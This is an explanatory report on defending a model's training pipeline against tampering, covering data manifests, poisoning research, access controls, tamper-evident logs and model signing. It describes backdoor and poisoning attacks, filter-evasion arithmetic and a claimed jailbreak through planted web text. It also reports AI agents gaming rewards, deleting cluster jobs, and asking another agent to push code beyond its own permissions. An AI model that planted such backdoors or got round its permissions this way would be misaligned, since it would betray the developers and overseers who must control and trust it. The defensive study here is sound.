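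Each doubling of the dataset adds only one hash to the proof. For a billion documents, the proof contains 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. The tree also helps the company find changes quickly. If two copies of the dataset have different roots, the company compares the two values below the root, follows whichever differs, and reaches a changed document in 30 steps without rereading the rest. Many machines can build different branches at the same time.

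The company can also prove that a document was absent if it sorts the entries by hash before building the tree. It then shows the auditor two neighbouring entries, one on either side of where the document's hash would have been. This rules out only exact copies, since one extra space changes the hash. Finding near-copies of a poisoned page requires searching the text itself, so the company must keep the documents as well as the tree.

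### How few poisoned documents an attacker needs

The data can be poisoned even if all these records are accurate. If an attacker planted a page on 3 March and Larch's company collected it on 4 March, the manifest would list the correct address, time and hash, and the training job would read exactly what the company approved. Whether a few such pages matter depends on how many it takes to change a model.

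Researchers used to express the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. This suggested that large models, which are trained on more data, were safer because an attacker would have to plant more material. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on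 twice the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, roughly how unpredictable the text is, with and without the phrase. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text.

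They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The figure of 250 comes from a study whose largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems have. The backdoor in the study produced gibberish, which is easy to teach and fairly harmless. Anthropic's summary of the work calls it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, but people often cite the figure as if it applied to any model and any behaviour. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training. In a smaller experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German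 faded slowly as training continued on clean text.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive later training and do harm. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then put the models through three stages of clean post-training to make agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command, and the researchers counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if the agent gave that command at least once in 32 attempts. With a trigger that might occur naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string as the trigger, it succeeded on 10.5% for the largest model. The poisoned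 models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

That 0.1% amounts to roughly half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, and they ran this test only once. The effect was much weaker than in the gibberish experiment, which used a tenth as many documents, although the two studies measured success differently. Hu and colleagues could not test the earlier finding about a constant number of documents, because all their models trained on the same amount of text.

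The evidence on model size is also mixed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models that learned to prefer one named entity to another from poisoned public discussions. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. These models were all very small, and clean training may remove a general preference more easily than a response to one trigger. Developers have good reason to worry about a few hundred bad documents, but the evidence does not support treating 250 as a safety limit.

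### The DeepSeek R1 claim

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the dataset, whereas a real attacker has to get it collected as training data. The DeepSeek R1 case would be an example of an attacker succeeding, but the only evidence that Banerjee and Aarne cite for it is Pliny the Liberator's own account, *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), co-written with Figueroa.

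A model with a search tool may also respond to planted text it never trained on, by fetching the text while answering. The Stack, a technology news site, reported a similar claim by Pliny about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max model. Pliny said the attack used the model's search tool to fetch instructions he had put on the internet months earlier. A third possibility is that the user's prompt would have got past the guardrails even without the planted text.

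Several tests could separate these explanations. Since DeepSeek published R1's weights, anyone can run the model without a search tool and see whether the trick still works. If it does, they can try the same prompt on a similar model that never saw the planted text, to check whether the prompt alone produces the effect. Finding the text in R1's training data would be the most direct evidence, but DeepSeek has not published that data. If the company kept a manifest, it could quickly check whether the repositories were included. Without such evidence, this is a plausible but unconfirmed case of training-data poisoning.

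### Random inspection and targeted screening

Suppose that 250 of Larch's billion documents are bad and the company inspects a random sample. If *b* of *N* documents are bad and the company inspects *n*, the probability of finding at least one bad document is about 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*b*. For a sample of one million, this is 1 − 0.999^250, or about 22%. For a 95% chance, the company would have to inspect about 12 million documents, and it would still expect to find only about three of the 250. At a minute per document, this would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of full-time work for one person.

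The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every bad document. One who recognises half of them needs to read about 24 million.

Targeted screening finds far more bad documents for the same effort. A classifier, a small model trained to spot suspicious text, could scan the whole dataset. If it flagged 90% of the bad documents and wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, it would flag 225 bad documents and about a million clean ones. Reading them all would take reviewers about as much work as reading the random sample of one million, which contains on average 0.25 bad documents.

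A language model can read the flagged documents first, or even the whole dataset. At 1,000 tokens per document, the dataset has a trillion tokens and would cost $100,000 to read at an assumed price of ten cents per million. The model can look for odd strings and also judge what a passage is meant to teach. But a document may contain instructions aimed at the model reading it, and a reviewing model with a hidden loyalty might let through documents that support that loyalty. Using models from two unrelated developers reduces the second risk.

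Screening finds only what the classifier or language model can recognise. Hu and colleagues warn that filters based on known patterns or anomalies would have little to detect in their poison. The company should therefore also have people inspect a random sample of the documents its filters passed, because random inspection doesn't require anyone to decide in advance where to look. The company can learn what its filters miss from any bad documents these people find.

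Banerjee and Aarne doubt that filters can ever be good enough. If an attack needs 250 documents to get through, the attacker can plant 25,000 to beat a filter that catches 99% of them, or 250,000 to beat one that catches 99.9%. For a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, they calculate that even 250,000 documents would be only 0.00029% of the text. Filters also discard good material by mistake, and a stricter one can make the model worse.

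The arithmetic leaves out what the company can learn from the documents it removes. If an attacker plants 250,000 documents against the better filter, about 249,750 of them end up in the removal log, and a reviewer who groups removed documents by source or wording has a good chance of noticing them. The reviewer can then use the manifest to find documents from the same sources that got through. A company can't do this if it deletes whatever its filters catch. In its summary of Souly and colleagues' work, Anthropic makes the related point that defenders have some advantage because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison. The log doesn't help if the filter misses every poisoned document.

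The filters need protection too. An insider could replace one with a less accurate version, or poison the examples used to train it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve every change, and that the company regularly plant known bad samples and check that the filters remove them. The company has to track these samples so that it can keep any the filters miss out of training. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest keeping the filters' workings secret and dividing them between teams, so that no insider can design poisoned data that passes all of them. This would slow the work and give a few people unusual power over the whole process.

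### Private post-training data

Post-training datasets are far smaller, so a company can inspect them more thoroughly. For a given number of bad examples, the share of the data it must sample to have a good chance of finding one is about the same whatever the size of the dataset. If 250 of 100,000 examples are bad, a random sample of 1.2% still gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, but that is only 1,200 examples. A company could have a language model read all 100,000 and ask people to read a large part of them.

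Recognising poisoned examples is the harder problem here, because an insider can tailor them to the filters. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack, Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples got past a language model screening the data even when it was given a description of the attack and the behaviour to expect. Against such examples, screening the whole dataset may be no better than screening a sample.

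The records therefore need to include more information about people and models than a web address provides. The manifest should name the author, supplier and reviewer of each example written by a person, so that if one turns out to be malicious, the company can remove everything else by the same author. It should likewise have an entry for each rater. Data from outside suppliers deserves extra scrutiny, and Banerjee and Aarne note that suppliers still lack good ways to prove that nobody tampered with it before delivery.

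When a model wrote a training example, the manifest should name the model and its version. Researchers have found that one model can pass a trait to another through text that appears unrelated to it, an effect known as subliminal learning. This occurs when both models derive from the same base model, which is common when a company trains a new version on an older one's output. A reviewer can't see the trait in the text but can use the manifest to find examples written by a model with the same base. Forethought suggests particular caution with data generated midway through a training run, since an attacker with access to the unfinished model could tailor examples to it.

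Some post-training data is public. If the company downloads a public set of example conversations, outsiders may have planted something in it, so it needs the same hashing and screening as web text. Once the company edits those conversations, insiders have had access too, so the record should show both the public source and the internal edits.

### Anthropic's oversight of post-training data

Anthropic is one of the few developers to have published the outcome of a check on its post-training data. In February 2026 it set a goal of reviewing a representative sample of the data and rewards used to train its production models. The reviewers looked for serious conflicts with Claude's Constitution, the public document that describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, but the goal covered only conflicts that Claude itself could detect. An update of 19 October 2026 in Anthropic's *Previous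 goals* (2026) reports that the process found nothing beyond what existing reviews were already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. It later repeated the check on a sample of training data and again found nothing.

This was a reasonable way to look for training examples that would teach Claude to behave badly, and stopping a duplicate check saves effort. But the review is weak evidence against tampering, because the reviewers weren't looking for it. An example can agree with every line of the Constitution and still belong to a set that teaches a backdoor. Examples poisoned by a method like Phantom Transfer would probably pass, since Claude would have to notice what another language model missed even with a full description of the attack.

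The update gives neither the size of the sample nor the share of planted bad examples that the process would catch. The catch rate can matter more than the sample size. Suppose a dataset contains 250 bad examples and the company reviews 1% of it. If the reviewer recognises every bad example it sees, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one. If it recognises only one in twenty, the chance falls to 12%. Someone who initially thought tampering was 5% likely should lower that estimate to 0.4% after a clean result in the first case, but only to 4.4% in the second.

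Deliberate tampering is presumably rare, so even a perfect check for it should find nothing in most months. A run of clean results is therefore a poor reason either to stop the check or to trust it. A published count of the planted examples that reviewers caught, including some that look harmless one at a time, would be much better evidence of whether the check works.

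## Controlling and logging changes during training

Even if Larch's company starts with clean data, somebody could compromise the model by changing the code that reads the data, the reward model that scores Larch's answers, or a checkpoint in storage. Hundreds of people and programs may need some access to these over seven months, so the company has to decide who can change each one and keep records that show it enforced those decisions.

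### Access to the training system

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its work requires. An attacker needs read access to the weights to steal a model, but write access to tamper with it. Researchers often have to read checkpoints to test them, but only the training job has to write them, so the company can deny write access to every person with little disruption to their work. A company that has worried mainly about theft may have restricted who can read the weights without checking who can change them.

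| Control | How it works for Larch | Record that shows it operated |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the training job can write checkpoints | Dated list of every account's permissions, with a log of their use |
| Approval by two people | A second person approves each change to data, reward models and settings | Both signatures on the hash of the exact change, with times |
| Code review | Someone who knows the code reads each change before it takes effect | Reviewer's comments and the version they read |
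| Restricted software | Machines run only programs on an approved list | The list, and a log of the programs that machines blocked |
| Isolated build system | A machine that nobody can log in to assembles the training program | Signed attestation naming the code, the libraries and the result |
| Short-lived credentials | Access expires after an hour or when the job ends | Log of each credential, its holder, the reason and the expiry time |

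An approver decides whether a change should happen, and a code reviewer checks that the code does what its author claims. One colleague can do both. The record includes the times when they opened and approved the change so that readers can spot approvals given without a real review, such as 900 lines of code approved eight seconds after being opened.

### One setting, from request to training run

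Suppose Larch's reinforcement learning uses version 7 of a reward model, and an engineer called Priya wants to switch to version 8, which is better at scoring arithmetic. She only has to change one line in a configuration file. But if version 8 had a hidden preference, training with it could instil that preference in Larch over millions of scored answers.

At 10:05 on 14 July, Priya files a request that gives her reason, the training run and the hash of version 8. She edits the line and signs the edit with a key stored on a physical device. Automated tests confirm that the hash belongs to a reward model that has already passed its own approval. Daniel, who is responsible for the file, compares the edit with the request and signs his approval at 11:40. His signature covers the hash of the edited file, so Priya needs his approval again if she makes any further change to it.

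The build system then fetches the approved version, packages it with the libraries it needs, and signs an attestation listing the inputs and the hash of the finished package. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to chips, checks the attestation and both signatures before it starts the job at 14:10. It gives the job a credential that lets it read the dataset and write to one checkpoint folder until the job ends. As the job starts, it hashes the settings and the reward model it actually loaded and sends the hashes to the log.

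An auditor should start with those last hashes and work backwards to the attestation, the approval and the request. Starting with the requests would confirm that approved changes reached a run, but would miss a run that nobody requested.

Training can also go wrong at night, when Daniel is asleep. If the company has no emergency procedure, its engineers will improvise one. A sensible procedure lets the engineer on call pause a run or restart it from a recent checkpoint, and has a second person review the decision the next day. Restarts need careful records because they give someone an easy opportunity to swap the model. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing it game its rewards (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). That decision was legitimate, but in a bare list of checkpoints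 it would look much like tampering. The log needs to show who approved the restart, why they approved it, and the hash of the checkpoint from which training resumed.

### Making a log tamper-evident

Somebody administers the log, and Larch's claim covers that person too. A tamper-evident log links its entries so that changing an old one affects every later one. Suppose it begins like this:

1. 10:05. Priya requests version 8.
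2. 11:40. Daniel approves.
3. 14:10. Job 5531 starts with version 8.

The logging software hashes the first entry. It then joins that hash to the second entry and hashes the result, and it repeats this step for each new entry. In symbols, *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ), where *e*ₙ is the latest entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". If an administrator later replaces Daniel's name with somebody else's, the second hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who kept a copy of a later hash can tell that the log has changed. Some logs instead use the hash trees from the previous section, which let an auditor check one entry without reading the rest.

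Linking alone doesn't stop an administrator who controls the whole log, because they can alter an entry and recalculate every later hash in seconds. The company therefore has to keep copies where the administrator can't reach them. The software can copy each entry as it arrives to storage run by another team or, better, another company. At least for training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that physically allows data to be written only once, and this suits logs just as well.

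External timestamps prove that log entries existed by a given time. The software sends the latest hash to an outside service at regular intervals, such as every ten minutes, and the service adds the time, signs both and returns them. The service receives only the 32-byte hash, which reveals nothing about the training run. The administrator then can't alter or backdate an earlier entry without contradicting the signed hash. They can still rewrite the newest entries for up to ten minutes, unless outside copies of those entries arrive immediately.

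The company must then regularly compare the log with records kept for other purposes, such as the scheduler's list of jobs, the bill for computing time and the checkpoints in storage. If the scheduler started 412 jobs in July and the log has approvals for 411, somebody has to explain the job without a logged approval. Someone who administers neither system should make these comparisons, and each one should have its own log entry, including any unexplained differences.

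### What an administrator could still hide

Linked hashes protect only what reaches the log. An administrator could prevent an event from being recorded, or give a false reason for a real one, and the hashes would preserve the false record. If the administrator used a colleague's account, the log would attribute their actions to that colleague. They could also show the company one version of the log and the auditor another, unless both check their version against the same outside copy.

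Missing log entries are easier to notice if the software writes one at regular intervals even when nothing has happened. An accident at Anthropic shows why missing entries deserve attention. It affected a system that collected feedback from contractors and had about 50,000 users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites the company's August 2026 risk report, which disclosed that the filters had been off for eleven months. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) traces this to one setting, intended for internal testing, that disabled both the blocking and the classifier's logs.

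These filters guard against misuse rather than tampering, but a control on training code could fail in the same way. A count would have exposed the problem, because the system was handling millions of conversations and the classifier was logging none. Anthropic had kept the conversations separately, so it could later search them with a newer model. It manually checked 62 that the model had flagged as high-risk and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. A control and the record of its operation should therefore never depend on the same switch.

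### Executives with override rights

An executive can tamper with Larch through subordinates. If Priya and Daniel both report to the same vice-president, that person can tell one to make a change and the other to approve it, and the log will show two signatures for one person's decision. For changes to reward models, training data and the logging system itself, at least one approver should work outside the requester's chain of command. The record should include each approver's manager at the time of approval, since an auditor can't reliably reconstruct last year's organisation chart.

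Companies need a way to override their controls, for example during a fire or a cyberattack. An override should expire within hours and immediately alert someone executives can't dismiss, such as a member of a board committee. Nobody with override rights should administer the logs. Even so, a chief executive with enough time could replace the head of security and choose a more obliging auditor, but copies of the log held outside the company would still preserve the evidence up to that point.

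Junior staff also deserve attention because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, researchers who work directly on training have access to the data and weights, and their actions attract less notice than an executive's. Banerjee and Aarne add that US computer-fraud law probably applies to an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access, though they know of no court case that has tested this. A written approval rule, and a record of the employee evading it, would presumably help a prosecutor show that the access did not authorise the change.

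### AI agents that write and approve code

The official US definition of an insider threat covers people who misuse authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies it to AI models in government agencies and argues that insider-risk programmes have yet to adapt to them. The definition also suits a developer's coding agents. An agent might misuse its access wittingly, by pursuing a goal of its own, or unwittingly, by following malicious instructions hidden in a web page it reads.

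Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges into its codebase, and that an internal version of its Claude Tag agent does more than half of the merging. For some codebases, people must approve every change. For others, several agents review each change, each looking for a narrow class of problem, and people check a sample of the approvals, weighted towards risky code. The company logs the reasons for every automated approval. A new reviewing agent can only comment on changes until it has earned trust, and the security team tests it by trying to get malicious changes past it.

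Those tests are valuable because they can show how often a reviewer catches an attack. Sampling is weaker because if people check 5% of automated approvals at random, a single malicious change has a 5% chance of reaching them. With ten such changes, there is a 40% chance that people will see at least one. Weighting the sample toward code that the company already considers risky improves the odds for that code, but a person should review every change that could affect what a model learns.

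Clinton argues that separate reviewing agents don't share biases and blind spots. This argument is only partly convincing if the agents are all versions of Claude, which is why two copies of one model count as a single person in Larch's claim. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes small tests of whether Claude, acting as a monitor, would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing concerning but concedes the scenarios were probably not very realistic. A human approver, or a model from an unrelated developer, would be a better second party.

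An agent can also get around its own permissions by asking another agent to act for it. Clinton describes an agent that investigated faults in Anthropic's services. It could read production logs, write documents and post messages in company channels, but it could not change code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude that could write code and asked it to push a fix. Human review stopped the change. A list of an agent's permissions should therefore show which other agents it can contact, since it may persuade them to use their access on its behalf. The log should also link the second agent's change to the first agent's message, or an investigator would blame the wrong agent. Anthropic says it now logs every message between agents, along with the agents' approvals and other actions.

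Agents with ordinary access can also do damage by accident. Anthropic reports two incidents in which Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of jobs on the company's computing clusters by mistake. The model has no permission to manage access controls, so at least it cannot directly widen its own access.

### Malicious libraries

Most of the code in a training program comes from libraries written outside the company. A program called pip usually downloads them from PyPI, a public collection of Python software that anyone can add to. Each library can require others, so one line in a configuration file may install dozens of libraries that nobody at the company chose.

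In December 2022, an attacker exploited this in PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models. PyTorch's nightly version, an experimental release rebuilt daily, required a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own server. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. Pip installed that copy instead of the developers' own for people who installed the nightly version on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December. The malicious package collected files and login keys from their machines. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected.

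A lock file would have prevented this at Larch's company. It lists the exact version, source and hash of every package, and pip can reject any package that doesn't match. The build system's record of what it installed would also have shown that torchtriton came from PyPI instead of PyTorch's server.

The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 was harder to recognise. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call models from many companies. Attackers obtained the project's publishing credentials and uploaded two malicious versions to its official PyPI page. The maintainers suspected that the credentials had leaked through Trivy, a security scanner in their build process that attackers had compromised earlier. A company whose lock file specified an older version would have been safe until somebody updated the file, and the change log would have recorded the update with a date and an approver.

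To catch the bad version at that point, the company would have needed a build attestation linking the published package to the project's public source code, because the malicious code was in the package but not in the source. Waiting a week before installing any new release would also have avoided both attacks, since the bad packages were gone by then, but it would delay urgent security fixes.

Both packages stole credentials, and no one has shown that either altered a model. But an attacker with a training engineer's credentials could make changes under that engineer's name. If Larch's company found such a package, it would list all affected machines from its build records, cancel the credentials on them, and check everything done with those credentials since the package was installed. Credentials that expire after an hour would leave much less to check.

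### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic has published a good deal about its own controls, most of it focused on preventing theft. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4, including more than 100 new security controls. The table below combines these measures with further controls from Anthropic's April 2026 update and shows separately how they help against theft and tampering.

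| Disclosed measure | Against theft | Against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow the copying of very large weight files | Very little, since a malicious change has no need to leave the building |
| Second person's approval for temporary access to weights | Stops one compromised account from copying them | Useful if it covers writing as well as reading |
| Storage rules that keep weights inside the company's systems | Block copies to outside storage | Very little |
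| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Shortens the life of stolen credentials | The same |
| Approved-software lists on staff devices | Block much of the malware that steals | Block malware that edits, but not approved programs with bad settings |
| Signed code changes, extra reviews and named owners | Indirect | Tie each change to a key and a reviewer |
| Build system that verifies signatures | Indirect | Makes it harder to insert code after review |

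The build system follows SLSA, a public framework for proving how software was made. Anthropic also requires outside partners that host its models to have more than one person review code, verify integrity and keep audit logs. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its security levels mainly by how well they prevent weights from getting out.

Anthropic's 2025 measures exclude "sophisticated insiders", defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. That presumably includes many of the people who train the models. The April update covers models that cause harm on their own and leaves out intentional misuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assesses sabotage by AI models, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological risk. An employee who deliberately corrupts a training run falls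 outside the main scope of all three documents, though many of the controls would hinder them.

The April update gives more detail on coverage. By then, people reviewed the large majority of the nontrivial code that Anthropic used directly in model development and infrastructure, but only some of its research code. A Claude model also compared the stated purpose of changes with their effects. Anthropic considered its monitoring a moderate defence against a model that plants weaknesses in code, but it considered its data reviews only a weak defence against a model that poisons its successor's training data. It had also found errors in its training and security processes while developing Mythos Preview, and judged that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

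Some of those weaknesses had already affected training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, each consisting of a task and the software that scores its attempts. Anthropic tries not to train on Claude's private reasoning, because doing so might teach a model to hide what it is thinking, but it found that a fraction of its runs had done so accidentally. It traced the problem to several faulty settings. In April 2026, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass review again before another run could use it. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and faulty scoring.

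These were accidents, but they are better evidence about Anthropic's controls than any list of those controls. The company could identify the affected runs and trace the cause, which requires usable records. But its reviews had let bad settings through, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so an attacker's change might have got through too. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning, and it has separately reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights.

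The Frontier Safety Roadmap addresses deliberate tampering by staff. Anthropic aims to have central records by 1 January 2027 and plans to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and agents. That goal was still open on 19 October 2026. A second goal, due on 1 July 2027, is to harden internal systems against attacks on the weights and on training. Keeping the records in one place makes them easier to search, but it also means that whoever administers them could rewrite a great deal, and the published goal for the records does not mention copies outside the company's control.

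## Signing model files and tracking versions

When Larch's training ends, the company has records of everything from the first web page to the final checkpoint. Engineers then copy the model files from the training system to cloud servers, a contractor compresses them, and strangers download the result. A signature lets each of these people check that they have the files the company approved.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that develops security tools for open-source software, has a standard for signing model files, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). OpenSSF launched version 1.0 of the signing software in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes the format, which works for models of any type and size.

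### From a folder of files to a signed manifest

A released model is a folder, usually with several files of weights, a tokenizer, a chat template and some settings. Signing and checking it takes six steps:

1. The signing software hashes every file in the folder.
2. It lists each file's name and hash in a manifest, in a fixed order so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It wraps the manifest in a statement that follows in-toto, a standard format for claims about how people made a piece of software.
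4. It signs the statement with a private key.
5. It saves the signed statement in a separate file, together with the public key or certificate that a recipient needs to check it. If the signer uses Sigstore, the software also enters the signature in a transparency log and saves proof of the entry.
6. Before using the model, the recipient's software checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares each result with the manifest.

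*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains why one signature should cover the whole folder. If the company signed each file separately, recipients would have to fetch and check many signatures, and they could end up with files from different versions. An attacker could also combine the tokenizer from one version of Larch with the weights from another, and every signature would still be valid. Keeping the signature in its own file lets the company sign the model without altering it or inventing a new method for each file format.

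CoSAI recommends signing model files as soon as they exist, because an insider could alter them between the end of training and publication. The company can sign them again when it publishes them. For Larch, the training job would sign the final checkpoint and the release team would sign each compressed version.

Recipients should check the signature straight after downloading and again just before loading the model, since somebody could change the files on disk in the meantime. Google, which helped to develop the software, also wants a check whenever someone uploads the model to a hub or trains it further.

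### Three downloads that should fail

Suppose Larch's 4-bit release has only three files, and that the company signs as releases@larch.example. Three customers download copies from different places.

| | Company's signed manifest | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7ae1… | 7ae1… | 7ae1… | e20b… |
| Tokenizer | 03bd… | 5c90… | 03bd… | 03bd… |
| Chat template | b816… | b816… | Missing | b816… |
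| Signer | releases@larch.example | The same | The same | releases@larch-ai.example |

Copy A has an altered tokenizer. The signature on the manifest is valid, but the tokenizer's hash doesn't match, so the check fails and shows the customer which file to replace.

Copy B fails because it has no chat template. A check that hashed only the files it found would have passed this copy. The customer's software might then have used a default template, and Larch would have behaved differently even though every remaining file was genuine. An attacker could also do damage just by adding one file to the folder, because some models come in Pickle, a file format that can run code when a program loads it.

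Copy C is the most dangerous. The attacker changed the weights, wrote a new manifest with the new hash, and signed it under a similar name. Every file matches that manifest, and the signature is valid. The copy fails verification only if the customer's software checks for a specific signer.

For this reason, the OMS command for checking a Sigstore signature requires the user to name both the expected signer and the identity provider, the service that confirmed who the signer was. For example, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* requires users of Granite models up to and including version 4.2 to check that the signer was granite.preview@ibm.com. A customer should get this name from the developer's own website or a contract. If it appears only on the download page, anyone who takes over that page can replace the files, the signature and the name together.

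### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

Maruseac and colleagues list several ways to sign, and the choice determines what a thief could do.

| Method | What the recipient needs beforehand | If an attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The developer's public key | A thief can sign anything until every recipient stops trusting the key |
| Certificate from a company authority | The authority's root certificate | The company can cancel one certificate and issue another, but a thief with the root key can issue new ones |
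| Sigstore's short-lived certificate | The signer's identity and the identity provider | An old key is useless, but someone who takes over the signer's account can obtain new certificates |

A long-lived signing key is the simplest option, and recipients can check its signatures without an internet connection, but the company has to guard the key for years. It should keep the key in a hardware device that signs files without releasing the key, and require two people to approve each use. The key should never be on the training cluster, where hundreds of people and programs might reach it.

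A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a named person or organisation. It lets the company replace a key without asking every customer to install the new one. A certificate signed only by the company itself, and not by an outside authority, attaches a name to the key but gives no evidence that the name is right.

Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived signing key. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training job first proves its identity to an identity provider, much as a person does when logging in to a website with a Google account. Sigstore then issues a certificate for a new key, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into the transparency log. Recipients can check the signature years later because the log shows that the job signed while the certificate was still valid.

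Sigstore's log prevents a rogue insider from secretly releasing a model as if the company had signed it, although its developers say it prevents the release itself. Somebody at Larch's company has to watch the log for every entry under the company's name and match it to an approval. Otherwise, a false entry could go unnoticed in the public log for months.

A public log also shows when the company signed something, from which competitors may infer that a training run has ended. OMS allows a private Sigstore service, but then the company runs the log itself and needs outside copies of it for the reasons given in the previous section. One compromise is to record checkpoints in a private log and releases in a public one.

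### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature on Larch shows that someone with access to the company's key or account signed these exact files. It does not rule out tampering during training, and Google says users can trust a signed model only if they assume that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Signers can also lie. CoSAI distinguishes a claim that a file has a certain hash from claims about how the developer made the model or how it scored on a test. Recipients can check the first by hashing the file. For the others, the signature establishes only who made the claim, though a recipient who catches the signer lying can refuse to trust that signer again. The risk of losing trust deters a large company with an established reputation much more than it deters the owner of a new anonymous account.

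The signature doesn't show that the key was safe, either, and an attacker who can alter Larch before it is signed doesn't need the key. The 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds worked this way, although CoSAI cites it as an example of a leaked key. The intruders inserted malicious code into the company's product, which SolarWinds then signed in the normal way.

CoSAI also says that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence if a model fails, which goes too far. A signature can help a developer show that somebody else altered its model after release, but if the signed files themselves contain a backdoor, the signature shows that the developer released them.

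### The time it takes to hash a model

If Larch has 500 billion weights of 16 bits each, the uncompressed model takes up one terabyte. A computer that hashes 2 gigabytes a second needs 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes, to check it. The 8-bit version takes about 250 seconds and the 4-bit version about 125.

An eight-minute delay is negligible at the end of a seven-month training run. The delay matters more for the hosted service, where each new server would wait four extra minutes before answering a customer. Engineers under pressure might then check the files once and skip later checks. OMS can reduce the wait by hashing several files at once, and CoSAI suggests splitting very large files into pieces. These measures help as long as the storage can supply the data fast enough.

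In 2025, two groups proposed moving the hashing to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. *Sentry* loads the weights into the GPU's memory, divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes thousands of blocks at once. It then combines the results in a hash tree like the one for Larch's training data. The fastest version reads each layer in place. For the largest model tested, with 1.6 billion weights, this took 54 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 8.6 gigabytes when the layers were first copied into a single stretch of memory.

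The paper's headline figure is a speedup of up to 269 times over an ordinary processor, but that was with SHA3, a hash method that ordinary processors run slowly. With SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions for, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 30 times on the main test machine and reached 52 times on the A100, a data-centre GPU. The comparison also favours the GPU because the ordinary processor hashed the model in sequence instead of splitting the work among its 64 cores. The system runs only on NVIDIA's GPUs, and the tests don't show how it would perform on a model hundreds of times larger.

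In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) propose a similar design from Intel. If a model is too large for one GPU's memory, the GPU hashes it in chunks, or several GPUs each hash a part and combine the results. When fine-tuning changes only some layers, the software reuses the old hashes for the rest. They estimate that a company with 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each would need 50 to 100 hours to hash them one after another on an ordinary processor, which works out to about 2 gigabytes a second.

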